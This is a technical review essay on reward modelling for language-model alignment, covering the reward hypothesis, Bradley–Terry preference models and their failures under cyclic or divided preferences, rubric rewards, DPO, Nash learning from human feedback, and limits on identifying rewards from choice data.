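*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote with three colleagues at DeepMind, proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Sutton's older hypothesis was that a reward can express any goal, and this paper makes the different and bolder claim that pursuing almost any single reward in a rich enough world will produce perception, language, planning and the rest. For example, a squirrel that only minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff other squirrels. An agent given a reward of +1 for each round pebble might end up studying tides, persuading people to help and building a corporation. The paper's best evidence is AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames from wins and losses alone, although Silver and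 colleagues accept that Go is far narrower than the natural world.

They also argue that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that a person can supply it when nobody can define the goal beyond "I'll know it when I see it". They regard methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases.

An essay in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the paper's thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and criticises the paper for repeating it instead of giving evidence. The criticism has some merit, because if any clever behaviour counts as serving some reward, no behaviour could refute the claim. The conjecture that agents trained by trial and error will develop general intelligence is easier to refute, but the paper gives no date or amount of training by which this should happen.

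*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) accepts that one number may suffice for some abilities, such as learning and imitation, but objects to it as a general account. The paper notes that weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose that three taxi routes score 10 for speed and 0 for safety, 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and 4 for each. With any weights that add up to one, the balanced route scores 4 and one of the extreme routes scores at least 5, so the balanced route never wins, though many passengers would pick it. Strict priorities, such as the hospital's, don't fit into one number either. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that the single reward, not the list of rewards, is the special case, since it is a list with one entry.

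The taxi example rules out weighted sums, but not single numbers. Scoring each route by the lower of its speed and safety scores gives 0, 0 and 4, so the balanced route wins. That rule is harder to use when speed and safety build up over a long journey, because it applies to the two totals, and in general no fixed reward at each step reproduces it. An agent with a list of rewards also needs a rule for what to do when they conflict, and if that rule satisfies the axioms, a single reward would have been enough.

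Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger practical argument that an agent can adapt almost at once when its owner decides safety matters more than before, if it has learned about speed and safety separately. An agent that has learned only from their combined score has no basis for adapting. They also argue that even if a single reward could produce general intelligence, using one would be an unsafe way to build it.

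Evidence from animals is harder to interpret. Vamplew and colleagues argue that drives such as hunger, thirst, pain and social contact work over such different lengths of time that nothing could add them up into a single signal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues more cautiously that having many drives does not defeat the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula can merge them and the description of the situation can include how hungry the animal is. A drive that only has to reach a minimum on average is different, for the same reason as the courier's limit on late parcels. The paper also cites findings that individual dopamine neurons respond to errors about particular features rather than to one common error signal, and that artificial agents with several competing "selves" outperformed agents with one reward in complex, changing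 environments. This suggests that separate signals can be a good way to build an agent, but it leaves open whether a single number could describe the agent's goal.

### Goals that are not preferences

Bowling and colleagues assume that a goal is a set of preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges that assumption. It describes a "preferentist" approach made up of four claims: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. The paper argues that most work on alignment assumes at least two of these.

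Their main objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often on the spot. If I prefer one draft of a letter because it is kinder, my preference depends on what I mean by kindness, and a score fitted to my choices may not capture that meaning. My preference may also change with the occasion. They also deny that rationality requires people to fit all their preferences into one consistent ranking, and they note that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. For example, a sadist's preferences can satisfy all of its axioms.

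They propose instead to align a system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, negotiated by the people affected. They would keep learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. For other cases, they suggest representations that leave some options unranked or that state in logical form what should happen over time. They cover a lot of ground quickly and don't claim to prove any one thesis. Their proposal also leaves an engineering problem, since a developer who knows what a good assistant should do still has to turn that into a training signal.

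### Rubrics that end in one number

Since 2025 many developers have tried to do this with rubrics, written lists of criteria for a good answer. A language model checks an answer against each criterion, so the developer can see which ones it met. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each request has its own list of weighted criteria. The training reward is either the weighted sum of the criteria met, rescaled so that different requests are comparable, or one overall score from a language model that has read the list. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the weighted sum as the basic formula, though it also mentions feedback given as several numbers or as preferences. The usual method therefore combines the separate judgements into one number before the policy learns from them.

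Adding up rubric scores loses information. A rubric for medical advice might give 5 points for naming the warning signs of an emergency, 3 for the right dose and 2 for plain language. An answer that only names the warning signs earns 5, and so does one that gets the dose and the language right but leaves the warning signs out. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) finds another problem, that criteria with equal weights can affect the reward unequally. This can happen even when the judge correctly tells met criteria from unmet ones, because the gap between its scores for the two is wider on some criteria than on others.

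Researchers are testing these claims about how to combine criteria. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), "recomposing criteria into quality is where rubric rewards fail". In its experiments, training on a rubric made answers less appropriate. Two remedies, both of which still produce a single reward, recovered part of the loss. The first grouped the criteria without rewording them and counted a group only if an answer met every criterion in it, which recovered a third. The second had the judge score the whole list at once, which recovered nearly 40 per cent.

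The remedy proposed by Yazdani and colleagues does too. It replaces the fixed points with a statistical model from educational testing, which treats the pattern of met and unmet criteria as evidence about one underlying quality, much as an examiner infers ability from a pupil's right and wrong answers. With a small policy, their method scored 1.7 points higher than a standard training method, averaged over four sets of tasks. They say the method requires all the criteria to be signs of one shared target, so that a better answer is more likely to meet each of them. A rubric that asks for both thoroughness and brevity may not satisfy that condition.

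## How choices between two answers are turned into scores

A developer who writes a rubric has to state what makes an answer good. If she can't, she can fit scores to people's choices between two answers with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank chess players and sports teams.

### The formula and the training loss

Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same request. The model gives the chance that a rater prefers A as

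P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. The formula is simpler in terms of odds. If A wins 70 times out of 100, its odds are 70 to 30. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is exactly the difference between the scores:

ln(P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)) = r(A) − r(B)

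Developers train the reward model on pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer. The loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer's score is 2 points higher than the other's, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen answer's score is 2 points lower. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs.

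Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about raters. A rater adds a personal bias to each answer's fixed score and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between her two biases is drawn at random from the same bell-shaped logistic distribution, whatever the answers are. The probability that she picks one answer over the other therefore depends only on the difference in their scores. The assumption also rules out majorities that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as well as groups of raters with lasting differences in taste. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927, which makes almost the same predictions.

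There is some evidence against fixed scores. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analysed people's ratings in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that the typical rater treats similar requests inconsistently. Some of this inconsistency may reflect real differences between the requests.

### A prediction that data can contradict

Suppose that A beats B 70 per cent of the time, and B beats C 70 per cent of the time. Since log-odds are differences between scores, they add up along the chain:

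ln(70/30) + ln(70/30) = 0.847 + 0.847 ≈ 1.695

Log-odds of 1.695 mean that A must beat C about 84.5 per cent of the time. (Thurstone's model gives 85.3 per cent.) Anyone who collects enough votes on A and C can check the 84.5 per cent figure.

The prediction requires more than transitive preferences. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) sets out three weaker conditions for cases where A usually beats B and B usually beats C. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time. The moderate condition requires A's win rate against C to be at least the lower of the other two win rates, and the strong condition requires it to be at least the higher. If A beat C 75 per cent of the time, all three conditions would hold, but the Bradley–Terry model would still be wrong.

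Preferences can also fail all three conditions. Suppose raters fall into three equal groups, which rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB.

| Choice | ABC group | BCA group | CAB group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A wins two to one |
| B or C | B | B | C | B wins two to one |
| C or A | A | C | C | C wins two to one |

Each rater ranks the three answers consistently, yet the majority preferences form a cycle, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds around any cycle must add up to zero, because every score is added once and subtracted once. Here each of the three log-odds is ln 2, so they add up to 2.08. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting model gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50 per cent for each pair. Equal scores make the raters look indifferent, although every one of them has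 a strict ranking.

A developer would hardly notice this from the average loss, which is 0.69 with equal scores and would fall only to 0.64 if the model predicted the true two-to-one rates.

If the dataset compares A with B and B with C but never A with C, the scores fit the data perfectly. They rank A first and predict that A beats C 80 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 33 per cent. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same paradox to show that the fitted scores, and therefore the answer the policy learns to give, depend on which comparisons are in the data.

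### Tests on human votes

Few studies have tested the Bradley–Terry model on people's choices between language models' answers. Two from 2026 did, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Arena gives each language model one Bradley–Terry score.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, looked for cycles in votes between pairs of models. After excluding ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Xing split the log-odds into a part that some set of scores could reproduce and a cyclic remainder, which made up 4.2 per cent of the total. Chance alone produces some remainder, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the fitted scores. The remainder averaged 2.5 per cent in these simulations and reached 4.2 per cent in fewer than one in a hundred.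 No set of scores fully explains these votes, but the misfit is small, and the evidence weakens if a tie counts as half a win for each side. The votes also pool many users and requests, so the cycles may come from averaging, as they do in the three-group example.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the chain prediction on a much larger set of 1.8 million votes on 129 models. For each pair of models, they compared the direct votes with the result implied by each model's record against shared opponents. The prediction was accurate for unrelated models, but when two models were related, the stronger one won by more than predicted. Llama 3 70B was predicted to win 60.3 per cent of the votes that weren't ties against its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, but won 64.7 per cent of the 7,797 cast.

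Bakshi and colleagues express the effect as a multiplier on the log-odds. The multiplier was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted 70 per cent to 76. The figure for versions drops to about 1.2 under other ways of counting ties, but a smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction for all three kinds of pair. The economist Gérard Debreu anticipated the effect in 1960 with an example of two recordings of the same piece of music. Two nearly identical options differ in only a few details, so people tend to agree on which is better, whereas a choice between very different options is a matter of taste.

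The effect matters to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one, but it hardly changes the leaderboard. About 89 per cent of the votes are between unrelated models, and correcting for the effect moves no model by more than three places.

Neither study tests the choice model in the setting where reward models use it. A reward model scores one answer to one request, and raters often compare two closely related answers from the same policy. Bakshi and colleagues found a multiplier of 1.17 in people's choices between summaries written by the same model, but the effect wasn't clear in the training portion of the data alone, and they consider the question unresolved.

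Sun and colleagues note that each Arena model took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average, while in reward modelling raters typically compare an answer with just one other, once. Ordinary preference data therefore contain no sets of three answers that have all been compared with one another, so they can't reveal a cycle between particular answers. To look for cycles, a researcher would have to collect three answers to each of many requests and ask a large number of people to judge all three pairs, which would be expensive but not difficult.

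Studies that propose replacements for the Bradley–Terry model have mostly constructed their own preference cycles. They start from the UltraFeedback dataset, in which each answer has separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. As *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes it, the experimenters choose three answers so that A beats B on one quality, B beats C on another and C beats A on a third. This shows that a new model can learn a cycle, but does not measure how often people produce one. A survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, states that human preferences are cyclic but gives no rate. Rates have been measured for AI graders, whose verdicts violated transitivity between 4.7 and 15.3 per cent of the time in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026).

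Developers may also remove cycles before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, says that human preferences are often intransitive, but its pipeline corrects raw choices or gives them less weight when they form cycles that contradict a trusted reward model. If that model gives each answer one score, it must contradict at least one choice in every cycle. The clean-up probably removes many mistakes, since the resulting labels agreed with human checks more often than labels from people alone. But it can also delete real disagreements like those of the three groups, and anyone who tests the cleaned data for cycles will find fewer than people produced.

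### What training learns when the formula is wrong

Training produces scores whether or not the formula is true. For every pair of answers, there is a true rate at which people prefer one to the other. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that, with unlimited data, training finds the scores whose predicted rates are closest to the true ones, counting each pair in proportion to how often it appears in the data. The measure of closeness is Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting with the wrong probabilities. If the formula is true, the predicted rates for the pairs in the data are exactly right, although the comparisons don't fully determine the scores. If it is false, more data of the same kind won't make them exactly right, and changing the mix of pairs changes the scores.

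Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data that guarantees the formula holds. If, for each request, a developer independently draws the chosen answers from one source and the rejected answers from another, the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, and an answer's score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the first source is to produce it than the second. Developers do something similar when they have a strong model write all the "good" answers and a weak one write all the "bad" ones. An excellent fit on such data reflects how the developer built the pairs and is not evidence about how people choose.

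The best-fitting scores can also rank answers wrongly even when the majority prefers the better answer in every pair. In this example, with proportions taken from Xing, A is truly the best of three answers and C the worst. A's advantages are subtle, so it beats B and C only 55 per cent of the time each. B's advantage over C is obvious, and B wins 73 per cent of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted scores are about 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest because it beats C by so much, although most people prefer A to B. Xing attributes this to raters' limited attention. A near-even split may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw few raters notice, and the formula treats both as a small difference in quality.

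### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend the use of the Bradley–Terry model on different grounds. They argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, not predict how often people prefer one to another, because its job is to identify the good ones. Any scores that rise whenever the true reward rises will do, so in their view the exact formula doesn't matter much. They add that other methods can also recover the order, such as training an ordinary classifier with each chosen answer labelled positive and each rejected answer labelled negative. They compared such classifiers with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two datasets and various rates of labelling error, and concluded that classifiers are a workable and more flexible alternative.

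The defence works well when a system writes several answers and the reward model picks the best, but less well for reinforcement learning, which maximises the average score. Suppose one policy always writes answers that score 2, while another writes answers that score 0 half the time and 3 half the time. The first policy has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. Squaring every score keeps the answers in the same order but changes the averages to 4 and 4.5, so the second policy wins. The defence also fails when no correct order exists, as with the three groups, or when training doesn't find it, as in the example with the subtle answer.

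### Comparing answers without scoring them

A more radical response is to stop giving each answer its own score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (*Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, 2024) train a preference model that takes two answers together as input and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. These estimates need not be transitive, and they depend much less on which policy wrote the training answers than a reward model's scores do.

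Without scores, there is nothing to maximise in the usual sense, so they change the goal of training. They look for the policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π beats π′)

This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to write the preferred answer. To approach it, the policy writes one answer, and an opponent that blends the current policy with the one it started from writes another. The policy's reward is its estimated chance of winning. With the three groups, the equilibrium gives A, B and C a third of the time each, which wins exactly half the time against any rival. In voting theory, the same idea is called maximal lotteries. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that no mixing is necessary when one answer beats every other by a majority.

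Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture better reflects the diversity of people's preferences. They also show that when three groups are almost equal in size, a slight shift can make the RLHF policy switch from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the Nash mixture barely changes. The gain for users is less clear. If the policy always answers A, one group gets its first choice, one its second and one its last. With the mixture, everybody gets each answer a third of the time. This is fairer, but on average people are no closer to their first choice. Getting them closer would require finding out which group each user belongs to. Munos and colleagues tried the method on summarising text, with another language model as the judge, so their experiment didn't test whether people would prefer the results.

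Preference models are also expensive, because comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 evaluations, where a reward model needs 100. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this by giving each answer a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version each answer has two numbers, v and w, and the log-odds that A beats B are

v(A) w(B) − w(A) v(B)

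If w is 1 for every answer, this is the Bradley–Terry model with v as the score. If the three answers are instead arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, each beats the next, so the model can represent the cycle. On constructed cycles, this general preference model was almost perfect, while the Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. It also did better on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. But when Bakshi and colleagues used a model of this type to predict unseen Arena votes, it reduced the loss by at most 0.02 per cent, and it did worse than plain scores on pairs of models that were not compared in its training data.

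### Dropping the reward model and keeping the formula

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi set out the derivation. RLHF maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty, which is a charge for moving away from the starting model, and a number β sets how heavy the charge is. For a given reward r, the best policy π gives an answer y the probability

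π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model and Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z

A policy therefore implies a reward for every answer, based on how much likelier it is to write that answer than the starting model was. The last step is to put this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss. Z is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels:

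loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

If β is 0.1 and the policy has become twice as likely to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the difference in implied reward is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. This corresponds to a 53 per cent chance that a rater prefers the chosen answer.

DPO removes one source of error, a reward model that scores new answers wrongly, but keeps the assumption that scores explain choices. With the three groups, the best fit again gives A, B and C equal implied rewards, so the policy keeps producing them in their original proportions. Some variants change that assumption. For instance, identity preference optimisation replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that targets a fixed gap between the two answers, which makes the policy less likely to overfit when raters always agree.

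### What developers used in 2025 and 2026

The Bradley–Terry model is still the usual choice in published research, though companies may use other methods internally. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that its loss "remains a standard component" of reward models that output a single score, and that most work on these models has gone into better data and design. Raheja and Pochhi list standard RLHF, DPO and SimPO, a simplified form of DPO, as Bradley–Terry methods. *Skywork-Reward-V2* leaves intransitive models to future work.

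In practice, the main alternative to the Bradley–Terry model is the generative reward model, a language model that writes a critique before it gives a verdict. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reproduces DeepSeek's comparison of three 27-billion-parameter models on four benchmarks. The Bradley–Terry model averaged 68.6, a model that reads answers in pairs averaged 69.0, and a generative model averaged 69.9. Without RewardBench, whose test data may have leaked into training, the averages were 64.3, 62.9 and 64.5. Differences this small give developers little reason to switch. The similar scores are also weak evidence that the Bradley–Terry formula is true, because these benchmarks measure how often a model agrees with the labels, and a model doesn't score higher by representing cyclic preferences that the labels don't contain.

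## What preference data cannot determine

Even if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly true and a developer had unlimited comparisons, she wouldn't know every score. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. Several quantities that matter to a developer are not identifiable from comparisons.

### Scores for different requests

The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, and it can even differ from one request to the next. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to request x, and add an amount c(x) that depends only on the request, say 5 for every answer to a medical question and 0 for every poem. Raters compare two answers to the same request, so the addition cancels:

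(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Choices between responses to the same prompt can't reveal c(x), a term that depends only on the prompt, because it adds the same amount to each response's reward. If a reward model gives 3 to a medical answer and 1 to a poem, the medical answer isn't necessarily better.

Adding a constant c(x) to the score of every answer to a request x does not change the policy that RLHF aims for. DPO starts from a formula for the best policy, in which adding c(x) multiplies e^(r/β) by the same number for every answer to the request, and dividing by Z cancels that number. But the constant can make comparisons across requests misleading. A team might make such comparisons when it withholds every answer that scores below 2, or sorts requests by score to find its assistant's weakest topics. Even an average score can rise without any answer improving,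 if the mix of requests changes.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what many kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward. They ask which rewards would produce exactly the same data, and whether all of those rewards would also lead to the same result in use. The ambiguity is harmless if they would.

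In tasks with many steps, the counterpart of c(x) is potential shaping. It assigns each situation s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. A delivery robot might gain 5 points on entering the depot and lose 5 on leaving it. Over a whole history, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s) for the starting situation, so the total discounted reward shifts by the same amount for all histories with the same start. A chat assistant is the one-step case, with the request as the starting situation.

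Skalse and colleagues also show that inconsistent raters can be more informative than perfect ones. A rater who always picks the better history reveals only how the histories rank. If a rater makes more mistakes when two histories are close in value, the frequency of her mistakes also reveals how far apart they are, but only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula.

For most of the data sources Skalse and colleagues studied, the ambiguity about the reward is harmless if the aim is to find the best policy for the environment the data came from, but it may not be harmless elsewhere. Suppose a robot learns by watching a courier who uses a bridge that is open half the time. A reward of 10 for finding the bridge open and 0 for finding it closed averages 5, and so does a reward of 0 for open and 10 for closed, so both explain the courier's route equally well. In a town where the bridge is always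 open, the first reward gives 10 for the route and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for actions whose consequences differ between the two environments, a reward learned from such demonstrations could have any average value in the new one. The proof requires rewards that depend on what happens after an action.

### Wants and mistakes

These results assume we know how a person's choices follow from what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns a reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p.

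Take a woman who eats a biscuit at her desk every afternoon. At least three odd accounts fit everything she does:

- She wants to do exactly what she does, which has a reward of 1 while everything else has 0, and she always picks the action with the highest reward.
- What she does has a reward of −1 and everything else has 0, and she always picks the action with the lowest reward.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.

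Watching her for longer, or in other surroundings, would not rule any of them out. A sensible account might be that she wants to lose weight, quite likes biscuits and gives too much weight to the next five minutes. But this account has a reversed twin. Define the planner −p as the one that does with any reward what p does with its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so somebody with the opposite wants and the opposite planner behaves identically. The same goes for raters. One who tends to pick the answer with the higher score under r makes the same choices as one who tends to pick the lower score under −r.

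Scientists often choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Applying an account's planner to its reward produces the behaviour, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each odd account needs only that description and a short instruction, such as "reward whatever she does", so it is about as short as an account can be. The sensible account also has to specify how strong each of her weaknesses is and when it applies, which probably makes it longer. Its opposite, which reverses both the planner and the reward, needs only two extra minus signs. A preference for simplicity therefore tends to favour the odd accounts, and it can't distinguish the sensible account from its opposite.

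Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd accounts are short, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. This condition is needed because one could design a language that makes the sensible account short. They conjecture that sensible accounts are longer, and support this with evidence that judgements of rationality vary. In a 1974 study, for example, people disagreed about which of Allais's choices was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

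If no reward can be ruled out, a machine that tries to serve the woman also can't guarantee that its shortfall will be less than half the largest possible, whatever policy it follows.

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that nobody seriously believes the woman hates biscuits and is perfectly bad at avoiding them. They point out that people judge each other's wants all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that people didn't get these from observation alone. Common sense rules out the extreme accounts but helps less with mild ones. If raters tend to pick the longer of two answers, they may value detail, or length may sway them against their better judgement. The fitted score favours length either way, but the developer should want that only if raters value the detail.

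### Divided populations

Pooled pairwise comparisons can also hide how people disagree. Suppose half the raters in one population rank three answers ABC and the other half rank them CBA. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Raters in both populations split evenly on every pair, so the pooled comparisons can't distinguish the two populations.

| Question | Half ABC, half CBA | All six rankings equally common |
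|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 50% choose A | 50% choose A |
| B or C? | 50% choose B | 50% choose B |
| A or C? | 50% choose A | 50% choose A |
| Which of the three is best? | A 50%, B 0%, C 50% | A, B and C 33% each |

Asking people to choose the best of all three answers distinguishes the two populations, which pairwise comparisons can't do. With three answers, combining this question with the pairwise ones also gives the share of people who hold each ranking. For example, people who choose A over B, but don't choose A from all three, must rank C first, A second and B third. Their share is the percentage who choose A over B minus the percentage who choose A from all three, which is 50 − 50 = 0 per cent in the divided population and 50 − 33 = 17 per cent in the other.

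With four answers, people's choices may not determine how common each ranking is, even if they choose from every possible set of options. A population split evenly between the rankings ABCD and BADC makes the same choices as one split evenly between ABDC and BACD. Asking people to rank all four answers would distinguish the two populations. Sher, Fox and colleagues show in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings over Discrete Choices* that choices from varying sets of options generally only put bounds on how common each ranking is.

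Raheja and Pochhi's survey reports that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of rater and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Raheja and Pochhi credit this to "Qin et al.", but the paper they cite is by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as relevance and style. If half the people have one set of weights and the other half have the exact opposite, a score difference of d for one half is −d for the other, and the overall rate is

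½σ(d) + ½σ(−d) = ½

for every pair. With three answers the symmetry breaks. If one half scores A, B and C at 1, 0 and −1 and the other half scores them at −1, 0 and 1, the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 38 per cent of people choose A, 24 per cent B and 38 per cent C. Indifferent people would choose each a third of the time.

*The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012) proved the general theorem for a standard econometric model of consumer choice. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, one choice from three options per person is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, given infinitely many people. The features must vary enough, the options shown to a person must not depend on her tastes, and extreme weights must be rare enough. The word "necessary" in the survey is too strong, because the same paper shows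 that many varied pairwise choices by one person also reveal her weights. But the number of choices needed grows with the number of features, so this is impractical for a realistic reward model.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per person. Their algorithm sorted people into types and trained a policy for each type. When people chose between two options, the best available policy predicted the preferences of the two opposed personalities 51.5 and 55.0 per cent of the time. When they chose among three, accuracy rose to 58.4 per cent for both but fell slightly for the third personality. Although choices among three options make the types identifiable in theory, these results were still well below the 76.0 and 77.3 per cent that policies trained on the true personality labels reached for the opposed pair.

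When a division among annotators is hidden, the answer that wins the most votes can have the lower average score. Suppose 60 per cent of people score A 2 points above B, and 40 per cent score it 4 points below. A wins 0.6σ(2) + 0.4σ(−4), or about 54 per cent of the votes, although B's average score is 0.4 points higher. A population in which everyone mildly prefers A would produce the same vote. The average is meaningful only if one person's points are worth the same as another's. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, no method in a broad class that fits a model by minimising an average loss can reliably estimate how much score differences vary between people.

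### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

Reward modelling gets around the problem of wants and mistakes by assuming a formula for how people choose. A small error in the formula can have a large effect on the scores. Suppose that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model except that they click at random 2 per cent of the time. The true rate is then 0.98σ(d) + 0.01, which is never more than one percentage point from the assumed rate. A developer who doesn't know about the random clicks would infer these differences:

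| True difference in score | Rate under the formula | Actual rate | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.6% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 97.2% | 3.56 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.0% | 4.59 |

The error in the inferred score difference is small when two answers are close in quality, but it has no upper limit when one is much better, because the inferred difference can't exceed ln(0.99/0.01), about 4.6, however large the true difference is. A rude answer and one that recommends a fatal dose could get similar scores if both lose nearly every comparison with a good answer.

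Random clicks leave the answers in the right order, but systematic mistakes may not. If a smoker who wants to quit lights up on 29 evenings out of 30, a model that treats her lapses as random noise infers that she prefers smoking by ln 29, or about 3.4 points. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues showing that repeated mistakes mislead such models. Skalse and colleagues' guarantees don't cover these cases, because the guarantees rest on the assumption that people choose exactly as the learning algorithm expects.

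### Adding other information

One response is to build what psychologists know about human weaknesses into the model. Evans and colleagues modelled people who plan only a short way ahead or overvalue immediate rewards, and inferred their biases and preferences together. Another project started from a planner that makes random mistakes and adjusted it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try. These methods can estimate how heavily the smoker discounts her future health, but her behaviour can't confirm the normative assumption that this discounting is a mistake rather than part of what she wants.

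Simplicity becomes useful again once such an assumption is made. In *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, the economist Liang (2016) asks whether inconsistent choices come from errors or from several different preferences. Liang shows that minimising both the number of preferences and the number of unexplained choices can recover the exact number of preferences. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Liang assumes from the start that people try, imperfectly, to get what they prefer.

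Developers can also combine several kinds of feedback. Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources together narrow down the reward more than either does alone, if each can rule out rewards that the other can't. Most of the sources they studied leave similar gaps when the data all comes from one environment, so they suggest collecting it in several. For a chat assistant, raters could mark each answer as acceptable or not. If the probability of "acceptable" is σ(r(x, y)), adding c(x) to the reward changes that probability, so these marks would make scores for different requests comparable. The developer would then have to assume that raters apply the same standard to poems as to medical advice. More feedback doesn't separate what raters want from their mistakes, because raters can also be biased when they mark answers.

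Recent work has made the clearest progress on interpreting disagreement. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) start from an even split of votes between two answers. They also ask the same rater again and let raters decline to choose.

| Raters | First vote | Same rater disagrees with herself | Declines if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose at random each time | 50/50 | 50% | 0% |
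| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 50/50 | 0% | 0% |
| None has a preference, but the form requires a choice | 50/50 | 50% | 100% |

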